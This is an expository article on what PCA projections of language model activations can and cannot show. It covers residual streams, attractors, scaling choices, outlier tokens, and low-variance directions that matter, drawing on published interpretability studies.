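# What low-dimensional plots of a language model's activations can and cannot show

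## Activations, principal components and attractors

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. In doing so, it produces a very large number of intermediate values. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how these models work internally, often plot these values as a point or a path on two or three axes, which they usually find by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique. They may then call a path a reasoning trajectory, or a place where paths bunch together an attractor. The word "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where it has an exact definition, and a plot alone cannot show that the definition is met.

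### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024 with public weights, is a convenient example because it is small and many researchers have worked on it. Like other language models, it operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so a page of 2,000 characters is roughly 500 tokens.

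The model first replaces each token with a list of 4,096 numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part combines information from a token with information from the tokens before it, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes 4,096 new numbers and adds them to the ones already there, so that for one token

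$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: the sum of the original embedding and the output of all the layers so far. Every layer takes its input from the total and adds its output back into it. After layer 32, a final step converts the list for the last token into probabilities for the next one.

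An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In this space, called the full space, distances and angles follow the same formulas as in three dimensions. Nobody can draw it, and a flat plot for every pair of coordinates would mean 8,386,560 plots, with little reason to expect any one of them to be informative. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate the whole space, and the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. A direction that is a weighted mixture of many coordinates may be far more informative, and the practical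 problem is to find it.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B twice in each layer, just before the attention part and just before the MLP, at the last token of each passage. That makes 64 activations, or 262,144 numbers, for a single token, and a thousand passages give 64,000 points in the full space. A trajectory is any ordered sequence of activations. The 64 points of one passage form a trajectory ordered by depth, but the order can also run over successive tokens, the steps of a written argument, or repeated passes through the same layers. All of these look alike when plotted, because each is drawn as a line joining dots.

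### Principal component analysis

*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) introduces PCA with the example of a ball on a spring. The ball moves back and forth along one line, but an experimenter who does not know this films it with three cameras at arbitrary angles. Each camera records two coordinates, so every frame yields six numbers, although one would be enough to give the ball's position along the line. Ten minutes of filming at 120 frames per second yields 72,000 of these six-number records. PCA can recover the line of motion from them if the ball's motion is much larger than the measurement noise.

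The procedure starts with a table of $n$ rows, one for each recorded activation, and $p$ columns, one for each dimension. The analyst first centers the data, which means computing the average activation $\mu$ and subtracting it from every row to give a centered table $X$. From this comes the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n} X^{\top} X,$$

a square array with the variance of each column on its diagonal and, elsewhere, a measure of how far each pair of columns rises and falls together. For any direction $u$ of length one, the variance of the data along that direction is $u^{\top}\Sigma u$. The first principal component $u_1$ is the direction that makes this quantity as large as possible. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the solution in standard form: $u_1$ is the leading eigenvector of $\Sigma$, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the stretching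 factor $\lambda_1$ equals the variance along it. The second component is the direction of greatest variance among all those perpendicular to the first, the third is perpendicular to both, and so on until the dimensions run out.

The coordinate of an activation $x$ on axis $k$ is then

$$z_k = u_k \cdot (x - \mu),$$

that is, multiply each centered number by the matching weight in $u_k$ and add up the results. The projection of $x$ onto two axes is the pair $(z_1, z_2)$, and a plot shows this pair in place of the full list. The explained variance of axis $k$ is its share of the total:

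$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_p}.$$

For a plot on two axes, the relevant figure is $r_1 + r_2$. Most software skips the covariance matrix and applies a singular value decomposition to the centered table, as Fernando and Guitchounts did. This gives the same axes, and the squared singular values replace the $\lambda$'s in the formula.

Four points in three dimensions are enough to see every step. Take A = (9, 7, 5), B = (7, 9, 1), C = (1, 3, 5) and D = (3, 1, 1). Their average is (5, 5, 3). After centering, the variances of the three columns are 10, 10 and 4, for a total of 24. The first two columns have a covariance of 8 and the other pairs have none, so

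$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 & 0 \\ 8 & 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 0) gives (18, 18, 0), which points in the same direction and is 18 times as long. This direction is the first principal component, with a variance of 18. Scaled to length one, it is (0.707, 0.707, 0). The second component is (0, 0, 1), with a variance of 4, and the third is (0.707, −0.707, 0), with a variance of 2.

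| Point | Original | Centered | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 (dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 7, 5) | (4, 2, 2) | 4.24 | 2 | 1.41 |
| B | (7, 9, 1) | (2, 4, −2) | 4.24 | −2 | −1.41 |
| C | (1, 3, 5) | (−4, −2, 2) | −4.24 | 2 | −1.41 |
| D | (3, 1, 1) | (−2, −4, −2) | −4.24 | −2 | 1.41 |

In the plot, the four points form the corners of a rectangle. The explained variance is (18 + 4)/24, or 91.7 percent. The remaining 8.3 percent lies along the third axis, on which the points are alternately above and below the plane of the plot. Mapping A's plotted position back into three dimensions gives (8, 8, 5) instead of its actual position, (9, 7, 5), and the plot doesn't show this error.

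The first two principal components span the plane with the smallest total squared distance between these points and their projections, so no other flat plot does better by that measure (Jolliffe and Cadima 2016, *Principal component analysis*). Two axes work very well for one real data set in the paper, which has nine measurements for each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first two components account for 78.8 and 16.7 percent of the variance, and they are easy to interpret as the overall size of a tooth and an aspect of its shape. How far activations fall short of this example has to be measured for each data set.

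Some features of a PCA plot come from convention rather than the data. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, so two programs can draw mirror images of the same result. Centering is also a choice. The ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, which plots activations from GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, omits it to keep the origin in place. In the example above, omitting centering would tilt the first axis by about 19 degrees toward the average point, so the axis would reflect the cloud's position as well as its spread.

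A deeper limitation is that PCA ranks directions by variance alone. Shlens states explicitly that PCA assumes the directions with large variance contain the interesting structure. This assumption holds for the spring because the motion is large and the noise is small. In a language model, a direction with little variance can still strongly affect the next token, because its effect depends on how later layers use it.

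### Update rules, fixed points and attractors

PCA also takes no account of order. Shuffle the 64,000 rows of a table of activations and the covariance matrix, the axes and the position of every dot stay exactly the same. An attractor is a different sort of object, because it depends on what comes after what. To speak of one, a researcher needs an update rule: a function $f$ that turns the present state of a system into its next state,

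$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t).$$

The state is everything the rule needs as input. In a transformer such as Llama, a single token's activation is only part of the state, because attention also uses the activations of other tokens.

Under the rule "halve the number," 8 becomes 4, then 2, 1, 0.5 and so on toward zero. Zero is a fixed point, a state the rule leaves unchanged, because half of zero is zero. It is also an attractor, because nearby numbers move toward it under repeated halving. Zero is still a fixed point under the rule "double the number," but it now repels nearby numbers. Starting from 0.001, doubling gives 0.002, then 0.004, and passes 1,000 after twenty steps.

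Repeatedly pressing a calculator's square-root key moves any positive number toward 1. Starting from 16, the display shows 4, 2, 1.41 and 1.19, and starting from 0.01, it climbs toward 1. If we extend the rule to negative numbers by taking the square root of the absolute value and keeping the sign, they settle toward −1. The extended rule therefore has two attractors, 1 and −1. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that settle toward it, so the basin of 1 is all the positive numbers and the basin of −1 is all the negative numbers. Zero, on the border between them, is an unstable fixed point. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* entry compares a basin to the land from which all surface water drains to the same low point.

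An orbit is the sequence of states that follows from one start, and a periodic orbit is one that returns to its start and repeats. The rule "change the sign" sends 3 to −3 and back. That orbit is not an attractor, because 3.1 and −3.1 alternate in the same way without getting any closer to it. Combining the two rules gives a rule that takes the square root of a number's size and flips the sign. Starting from 16, the sequence is −4, 2, −1.41, 1.19, and it approaches an alternation between 1 and −1. Every start except zero leads to the same alternation, so this periodic orbit is an attractor.

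In *Attraction and Repulsion (2001)*, a chapter of mathematical notes from Stony Brook University, a point $x$ belongs to the basin of a set $A$ if, for every neighborhood of $A$, however small, the orbit of $x$ eventually enters that neighborhood and stays there. Under halving, for instance, an orbit that starts at 8 is within 0.01 of zero from the tenth step on. An attractor is a state or set of states that the rule maps onto itself and to which all nearby states converge. MathWorld's *Attractor* adds the condition that an attractor must not split into smaller attractors with basins of their own. By that condition, 1 and −1 are two attractors under the plain root rule but form a single attractor under the version that flips the sign.

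Mathematicians have not agreed on one definition of an attractor. In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) noted that there was no agreement on the most useful definition and proposed one based on where orbits probably end up. His definition is broad enough to give every smooth compact system at least one attractor. Under MathWorld's definition, conservative systems, such as a frictionless spring, have no attractors. An author who reports an attractor should therefore define the term, though all of these definitions require a rule and depend on the long-run behavior of its orbits.

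A cluster of points in a plot is therefore not enough to show that there is an attractor. If you take a hundred numbers within 0.001 of zero and double them three times, they still form a tight clump around zero, even though doubling moves every nonzero number away from it. Repeated halving brings all numbers toward zero, but a hundred numbers scattered between −1,000 and 1,000 are still widely spread after one halving. Activations can also cluster without converging, for example because the prompts were similar. Telling these cases apart requires displacing the state, applying the same update many times, and checking whether the state comes back.

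### Where the practice came from

The plots are older than the transformer, which dates from 2017. In the early 2010s, neuroscientists who recorded many neurons at once, often in monkeys reaching for a target or making a choice, began to treat the firing of the whole population at one moment as a point in a state space with one axis per neuron. In *From Signals to Trajectories*, Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026) credit this approach with shifting the field from the responses of single neurons to the paths of whole populations, which often turned out to be smooth and low-dimensional. They also caution that PCA does not uncover independent neural sources or causal mechanisms. Some of the brain states that precede a movement were robust to noise, which was further evidence for attractors.

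Researchers studying recurrent neural networks brought the approach into machine learning. A recurrent network applies the same update with the same weights at every time step, so the definitions above fit it directly. With the input held constant, a researcher can search for states that satisfy $f(x) = x$ and check whether nearby states return to them. Fernando and Guitchounts cite 2019 work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found a line attractor in recurrent networks that classify the sentiment of a text. A line attractor is a line of fixed points that nearby states approach. The rule "keep the first number, halve the second" has a line attractor, and a system with one can store a running total as its position along the line.

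Fernando and Guitchounts applied the approach to Llama 3.1 8B by treating depth as time, though they acknowledged that transformers lack the inherent temporal dynamics of recurrent networks. Each of Llama's 32 layers has its own weights and runs once per token, so whether the term "attractor" can apply to such a model at all needs separate testing.

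## Recording the activations and choosing the axes

Treating depth as time is only one way to turn activations into a path. Before plotting, a researcher has to choose where in the model to record, how to order the points, which data determine the axes, and how to scale the numbers. The same model and text can give quite different pictures depending on these choices.

Activations can be recorded at several places within a single layer. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo recorded six per layer for their ICLR Blogposts article on GPT-2 and LLaMa. Two came from the normalization steps, which rescale a token's list of numbers before it enters the attention part or the MLP. Two were the outputs of those parts, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ in the formula for the residual stream, and two were the stream itself after each addition. Each output is a single update to the stream, which holds the accumulated result of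 all updates so far. A plot that mixes outputs with stream activations can show two separate groups for that reason alone.

### What the path runs over

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) distinguishes vertical from horizontal trajectories. A vertical trajectory follows one token through the layers. A horizontal trajectory stays at one layer and follows the newest token as the model writes. For a page of 500 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, a vertical trajectory has 32 points, one per layer, and a horizontal one has 500. Some researchers keep only the last token of each sentence or reasoning step in a horizontal trajectory, which might leave 25 points for the same page. Looped models, which apply the same block of layers many times before they answer, allow a third kind of trajectory, with one point for each pass through the block.

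| The path runs over | What stays the same | What changes between points |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, for one token | The token and the text before it | The weights |
| Successive tokens, at one layer | The layer and its weights | The token and the text before it |
| Ends of sentences or steps, at one layer | The layer and its weights | Everything the model has written since the last point |
| Repeated passes through one block | The token, the text and the weights | Only the activations |

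Vertical and horizontal trajectories are not comparable, even when they come from the same model. Neighboring points on a vertical trajectory differ by only one layer's output and usually lie close together. Neighboring points on a horizontal trajectory belong to different tokens, such as "the" and "volcano," and nothing in the architecture keeps them close. If the vertical plot is smooth and the horizontal one is jagged, the difference may have nothing to do with how the model reasons.

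Jaca and colleagues very slightly changed the input embeddings of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model set to always choose the most probable token, and tracked the gap between the disturbed run and the original across both layers and tokens. Across layers, the gap grew quickly at first, leveled off in the middle of the model and shrank toward the end. Across tokens, it typically stayed small, and sometimes shrank, while the two runs produced the same text, then jumped at the first token where they differed. Roughly 10 percent of the pairs of runs followed some other pattern. Seen alone, the result across layers might lead a reader to conclude that the model damps small disturbances, the opposite of what the result across tokens might suggest.

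### Which data determine the axes

The axes depend on which activations go into the table. If the table holds only one vertical trajectory, its 32 points span at most 31 dimensions after centering, and PCA finds the two directions along which they vary most. The trajectory will then fill its panel even if its steps are tiny compared with the differences between texts.

Pooling many trajectories gives them a common set of axes. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) pools five families of prompts in one two-dimensional projection for each of three small models. The axes then follow the directions in which the pooled activations vary most. If activations differ more between layers than between prompts, both axes may reflect depth, and the prompts will bunch together because the plot leaves out the directions in which they differ. Distances in the full space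 can show whether the prompts are actually close together. *Representations in Motion* (2026) computes all its similarities and its measure of rotation in the full space, and includes PCA plots for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only as illustrations.

Researchers can also average the activations within each condition before fitting the axes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserts each of 100 concepts into a model's activations at each of ten positions in a prompt, and repeats this 30 times. Averaging over the repetitions leaves 1,000 points per layer, plus one for the runs without an insertion. The paper then runs a separate PCA at each layer to get three axes.

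Averaging makes clusters tighter. If single runs have variance $\sigma^2$ around the center of their condition, averages of $n$ independent runs have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Suppose two conditions have centers 2 units apart, and single runs have a standard deviation of 3. Single runs from the two conditions overlap heavily, but averages of 30 runs have a standard deviation of only $3/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.55, and form two clean clusters. Such a plot is good evidence that the conditions differ on average, but it doesn't show that anyone could identify the condition from a single run.

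The plot also depends on what the analyst averages over. Ning and colleagues fitted axes to all their activations, then projected only averages to reduce clutter. When they averaged over passages, GPT-2's activations formed a wavy line in every layer. The wave came from the numbers the model adds to each embedding to mark its position in the text. When they averaged over positions instead, the wave disappeared, although the underlying activations were the same.

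Two panels with separately fitted axes do not share a coordinate system. Suppose the four points A to D from the PCA example are layer 1, and layer 2 keeps each point's first two numbers but triples its distance from the average in the third. The third column's variance rises from 4 to 36, so it becomes the first axis, and the old first axis, with a variance of 18, becomes the second. Point C moves from (−4.24, 2) in the first panel to (6, −4.24) in the second, and seems to have crossed the plot from top left to bottom right. On layer 1's axes, it only moves up, from (−4.24, 2) to (−4.24, 6).

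The sign of each axis is also arbitrary, so a panel with two axes has four equally correct versions. In a row of 32 panels, one per layer, a cluster can move from left to right between neighboring layers just because the sign of an axis flipped. One fix is to flip each axis where necessary so that it points in roughly the same direction as its counterpart in the previous panel. A better fix is to fit the axes once and use them, with the same limits, in every panel. Ning and colleagues suggest this for comparing a model before and after a change.

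Models of different widths cannot share one fitted set of axes. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) projects layer-by-layer paths from three Llama models, finds smooth curves ordered by depth in all three, and notes that the curves may differ by a rotation. But Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 dimensions and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a point in one space has no counterpart in the other. A reader can compare only properties that do not depend on the axes, such as the order of the points or the ratios of the distances between them.

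### Growing lengths and extreme first tokens

The length, or norm, of an activation is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Ning and colleagues found that the average norm rises gradually through the layers of both their models and jumps in the last layer. Variance scales with the square of the norm, so if one layer's activations have ten times the norm of another's, with the same relative spread, they contribute a hundred times as much variance. PCA on the raw numbers will therefore mostly describe the late layers.

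A single extreme token can distort the axes even more. Take 100 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. One coordinate equals 1,000 in a single vector and 0 in the other 99, while the remaining 4,095 coordinates each have a variance of 1. The average of the unusual coordinate is 10, so its variance is

$$\frac{990^2 + 99 \times 10^2}{100} = 9{,}900.$$

This coordinate's share of the total variance is 9,900/(9,900 + 4,095), or about 71 percent. The first principal component will point almost exactly along it. One vector will land near 990 and the other 99 near −10, so the first axis will show only which vector is the outlier.

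Real first tokens look much like this. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes a first-token activation in which coordinate 2,533 dominates all the others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's norm rises sharply at one particular layer, where its activation becomes nearly the same whatever the text. Pooling more texts therefore adds more copies of the outlier. The effect doesn't require a special marker at the start of the text. When Ning and colleagues gave each model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, as the first token, the vast majority of LLaMa's tokens developed very large norms. The norms rose after the first few layers and fell again near the end. A first token's vertical trajectory would therefore move far out and come back, and someone could easily mistake it for a loop.

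Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved how large the effect has to be. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token's activation, and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the others. It follows from their theorem that, without centering, the leading direction holds at least

$$\frac{M}{M+R}$$

of the total squared length. For the 100 vectors above this is 1,004,095/1,409,500, again about 71 percent. In six models they saw the first token's norm spike by factors of 1,000 to 10,000. If the first token in a 1,000-token passage is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, the bound is 99.9 percent. To test the cause, they removed the first layer's MLP output for the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The token then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

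Even after centering, the first principal component can account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it held 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in centered data from the middle layers of ten models. This share depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94 percent at layers 3 and 12, but 11 percent at the last layer.

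Several remedies are available, and each one distorts something. The table applies them to the 100 vectors.

| Remedy | Share of the outlier coordinate | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | The first axis shows only the outlier |
| Drop the extreme vector | 0% | A token that the model uses is missing |
| Divide the whole layer by one number | 71% | Steps between layers lose their true size |
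| Scale each vector to length one | About 1% | Differences in length vanish |
| Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | 0.02% | Tiny, noisy coordinates count as much as large ones |

Dropping the first token is the simplest remedy, and it does little harm if the plot is about later tokens. Its effect is also easy to check. Delisle and Tan found that dropping the token cut the first component's share from 97 percent to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Extreme activations can occur at other positions, so it is safer to look for them by norm. In a separate set of Qwen models, Delisle and Tan removed every activation whose norm exceeded 5, 10 or 20 times the median. Each cutoff removed about 0.8 percent of the activations in the early and middle layers they tested, which suggests a wide gap between the outliers and the rest.

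Standardizing each layer usually means subtracting its average activation and dividing by its spread. This stops the late layers from dominating, but subtracting the average also removes any movement that all the texts share from layer to layer. That shared path shrinks to a point at the origin, and the plot shows only how each text deviates from the rest. Dividing the whole layer by one number leaves the outlier with its 71 percent share. Dividing each coordinate by its own spread removes this dominance, but the plot then depends on the residual stream's arbitrary coordinate system, so rotating the space would change it.

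Scaling every activation to length one, as Ning and colleagues did when they plotted the progression through the layers, avoids that dependence and limits the influence of any one vector. But it keeps only the direction, so an activation that grows longer without changing direction would appear not to move.

Researchers can also subtract the first component and plot the next two. Delisle and Tan subtracted it before training a different kind of analysis tool, but added it back before returning the activations to the model, because the model uses it. If a plot omits the first component, the caption should mention this, since that component may account for most of the variance.

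### Attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2 and LLaMa

Ning and colleagues' main finding is that attention and MLP outputs, taken before the model adds them to the residual stream, occupy separate regions when projected with PCA. This held for both GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, with or without scaling to length one. The text came from books published before 1919, with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMa-7B. After leaving out the first token, they fitted PCA to the outputs from the middle layers and projected the averages over passages.

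They took layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and 6 to 27 of LLaMa as the middle layers, a choice they acknowledge was somewhat arbitrary. It is also unclear which GPT-2 they used, because they name GPT-2 Large but number its layers from 0 to 11, which fits the smallest GPT-2.

Averaging can make groups look more distinct than they are, so a second plot made without averaging is useful evidence. They made this plot with UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighboring points together, and compared activations by direction alone. They fitted it to 100,000 activations and plotted a different 500,000, and the two groups separated again. UMAP's results depend partly on chance, so an appendix in the ICLR Blogposts version reports repeated fits. The groups separated every time, but in three of six LLaMa runs a few distant outliers squeezed the other points into a smaller area. These outliers differed from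 the rest in direction, so scaling the activations to length one would not have removed them.

The separation between the attention and MLP outputs seems robust. It is less surprising than it looks, because different weights produce the two sets of outputs, which need not point in the same directions. The plots show that the outputs differ, but not what attention or the MLPs contribute to the model's answer.

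### Lines of thought

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Sarfati, Liu and colleagues built vertical trajectories from Thoreau's *Walden*. They cut the book into chunks of 50 tokens, regardless of where sentences ended, and typically ran 3,000 to 14,000 chunks through GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. For each chunk, they kept the last token's activation after every layer. This token determines the model's next prediction, and keeping only this token also excluded the first tokens, whose activations are extreme.

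They then applied a singular value decomposition to the activations at each layer, which gave them 24 sets of axes. Neighboring sets differed by only a slight rotation, but the rotations added up over the depth of the model. Plotting whole trajectories requires a single set, so they used the first three axes of the last layer. Plotted this way, 1,000 trajectories formed a tight bundle around a common path. However, those axes suit the last layer best, so the plot may leave out most of the differences between texts at earlier layers.

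To estimate how many dimensions matter, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the first $K$ axes of the activations after every layer and compared the model's predictions with the original ones. At $K = 256$, the two sets of predictions differed about 10 percent as much as predictions for unrelated texts do. They concluded that the trajectories lie on a curved surface of about 256 dimensions, of which the picture shows three.

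They also tried to predict where a trajectory would go. If $x(t)$ is an activation at layer $t$, their estimate of its position $\tau$ layers later is

$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^{\top}x(t) + w(t,\tau).$$

Read from right to left, the rule expresses the activation in the axes of layer $t$, multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the later singular value to the earlier one, and uses the results as coordinates on the later layer's axes. Across texts, the error term $w$ averaged zero and followed a bell curve, with a variance that grew by about 20 percent per layer.

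The extrapolated cloud of points matched the real one closely, but some of that agreement is guaranteed. If the table of activations at layer $t$ is $U_t \Sigma_t V_t^{\top}$, with one column per text, the rule turns it into $U_{t+\tau} \Sigma_{t+\tau} V_t^{\top}$, which has exactly the same axes and the same spread along them as the real table at the later layer. The errors for individual texts are therefore more informative than the match between the clouds. The signs of the axes also have to be consistent between layers, because flipping an axis at only one of them would give every prediction the wrong sign along that axis.

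The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, though in all but Llama 2 7B the last layer departed sharply from the prediction. The shape of the trajectories depends on training. When Sarfati and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values, the trajectories became nearly straight and parallel. When they reset only layers 13 to 24, the trajectories stopped advancing at layer 12 and spread out around that point.

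Sarfati and colleagues found that, in the trained model, random sequences of tokens followed a path similar to that of *Walden*, although a simple linear classifier could tell the two sets apart at every layer. A tight bundle of trajectories is therefore not evidence that the model is following an argument, or even that its input makes sense. They suggest that the meaning of a text lies in how its trajectory departs from the common path.

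## How much three axes leave out

Sarfati and colleagues needed about 256 axes to keep GPT-2 Medium's predictions close to the original ones, and their plot shows only three. Explained variance is the usual measure of how much a plot leaves out, but a plot may show the distinction that matters even when its explained variance is low, or miss it when the figure is high.

### Reconstruction error and distances

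The plotted coordinates can be mapped back into the full space. For a plot on $K$ axes, the reconstruction of an activation $x$ is

$$\hat{x} = \mu + z_1 u_1 + \dots + z_K u_K,$$

and the reconstruction error is the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Because the axes are perpendicular, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coordinates. Its average over the data is

$$\overline{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2} = \lambda_{K+1} + \dots + \lambda_p = (1-f)(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_p),$$

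where $f$ is the explained variance of the $K$ axes together.

Squaring the error makes it look small. In the example with points A to D, the average squared error is 8.3 percent of the total variance. But each point lies $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, from its reconstruction, which is 29 percent of its distance from the average of the data ($\sqrt{24}$, or 4.90). At an explained variance of 50 percent, the corresponding figure is 71 percent.

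Plotting also shrinks the distances between points. The mean squared distance between two randomly chosen points is twice the total variance, and on the plot it is twice the variance along the plotted axes. If those axes capture a fraction $f$ of the total variance, the root-mean-square distance shrinks to $\sqrt{f}$ of its true value, which is 70 percent when $f$ is 0.49 and 32 percent when $f$ is 0.1. The shrinkage varies from pair to pair, from none for two activations that differ only along the plotted axes to total for two that differ only along the dropped axes, which land on the same spot.

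Projecting points onto a PCA plot can't increase the distance between them, because the squared distance in the full space is the squared distance on the plot plus the squared differences along the dropped axes. Groups that are separate on the plot are therefore at least as far apart in the full space. Overlap on the plot doesn't show that groups are close, since they can be any distance apart along the dropped axes. Whitening the coordinates, which means dividing each one by its standard deviation, removes the guarantee about separate groups because it can stretch the minor axes.

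### A direction that the plot hides

Suppose a set of activations varies along 4,096 perpendicular axes. The first three have variances of 100, 60 and 40. The fourth coordinate is +1 for half of the activations and −1 for the other half. The remaining 4,092 axes each have a variance of 0.05.

| Axes | Variance | Share of total | On the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 200 | 49.3% | Yes |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.25% | No |
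| Other 4,092 | 204.6 | 50.4% | No |

Suppose also that the later layers use only the fourth coordinate, and that the probability of answering "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5z_4}}.$$

This gives 99.3 percent when $z_4$ is +1 and 0.7 percent when it is −1. Two activations that differ only in that sign lead to opposite answers but appear at the same point on the plot. Adding the fourth axis would raise the explained variance only from 49.3 to 49.6 percent, so explained variance alone would give little reason to include it.

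Measuring distances in the full space barely helps tell the answers apart. The root-mean-square distance is 28.45 between activations with the same answer and 28.52 between activations with different answers. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations, can identify every answer correctly by putting all its weight on the fourth coordinate.

For a claim about two groups, a more useful measure than explained variance is the share of the difference between them that survives projection. If $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages and $P\delta$ is its projection onto the plotted axes, this share is

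$$\frac{\lVert P\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

Here it is zero, although the plot keeps almost half of the variance.

The example is unusually simple because the answer lies along the fourth principal component, so plotting that component would reveal it. In a real model, the relevant direction may come after dozens of larger components or combine many components.

In real models, some informative directions account for little of the variance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The probe trained on 1,400 of these statements ranked almost every true statement above every false one among 600 others. At layer 25, its direction accounted for 3.28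 percent of the variance.

A harder task was to count how many of five cities were in a given country. In this task, the probe's direction held 1.12 percent of the variance, and the perpendicular direction with the most variance held 42.63 percent. Poulis and colleagues describe the true and false statements as almost indistinguishable on their plot. Yet the probe had a 0.82 chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, their centers are about 1.3 standard deviations apart, which is close enough for the groups to look like one cloud on a plot.

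Unlike in an ordinary PCA plot, they used the probe's direction as the horizontal axis and the direction of greatest remaining variance as the vertical one, which gave any linear difference between true and false its own axis. Across nine tasks, the two axes accounted for between 15 and 48 percent of the variance, averaging 34 percent. This design risks overfitting. With 1,400 points in 4,096 dimensions, a linear rule can generally separate even randomly labeled points, so the separation has to hold for statements the probe has not seen.

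The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives general reasons not to rely on variance. Much of the information of interest depends on context, and the features a model uses may be correlated, whereas principal components are always perpendicular. The review cites benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering (changing activations to alter a model's output). The concepts a model can put into words may also occupy only a small subspace.

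### Large axes with little information about the text

The opposite error is to assume that an axis is meaningful because it holds much of the variance. The first axis in the example above could hold 25 percent of the variance and record only each token's position in the text. Every passage, even one made of random words, would then trace an orderly path across the plot.

Delisle and Tan tested how much information the largest axis holds in several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, where this axis dominates, they replaced each activation's coordinate on the axis with the overall average, and the model's prediction error rose from 2.600 to 4.610. When they instead used the average for the same token position, the error stayed at 2.600. The coordinate must therefore be roughly right for the model to predict well, but its value depends on the token's position and hardly at all on the text.

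In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component also explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, and 1.4 percent of the variation in token frequency. The length of the activation explained about as much. With the first component removed, the rest of the activation explained 78 and 92 percent, respectively. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, replacing the first component with position averages raised the prediction error from 2.578 to 4.437, so the first component in that model holds more than position.

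A dominant axis also inflates the explained variance of everything plotted with it. Delisle and Tan describe this problem for sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the first component. The same correction works for a plot. If the first component holds a share $w_1$ and all the plotted axes hold $f$, the plot keeps

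$$\frac{f-w_1}{1-w_1}$$

of the variance outside the first component. With $w_1$ at 96.6 percent and $f$ at 97.5 percent, this is only about 26 percent.

Even when the plotted coordinates explain most of the variance, the model may not be able to work from them alone. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, projected the activations of the smallest GPT-2 onto their leading components, ran the rest of the model from there, and measured the effect on perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

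| Dimensions kept | Explained variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Two dimensions were enough to capture 90 percent of the variance. Salfati's explanation is that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. But he also reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform across directions. If so, importance would be as concentrated as variance, and eight dimensions should have worked well.

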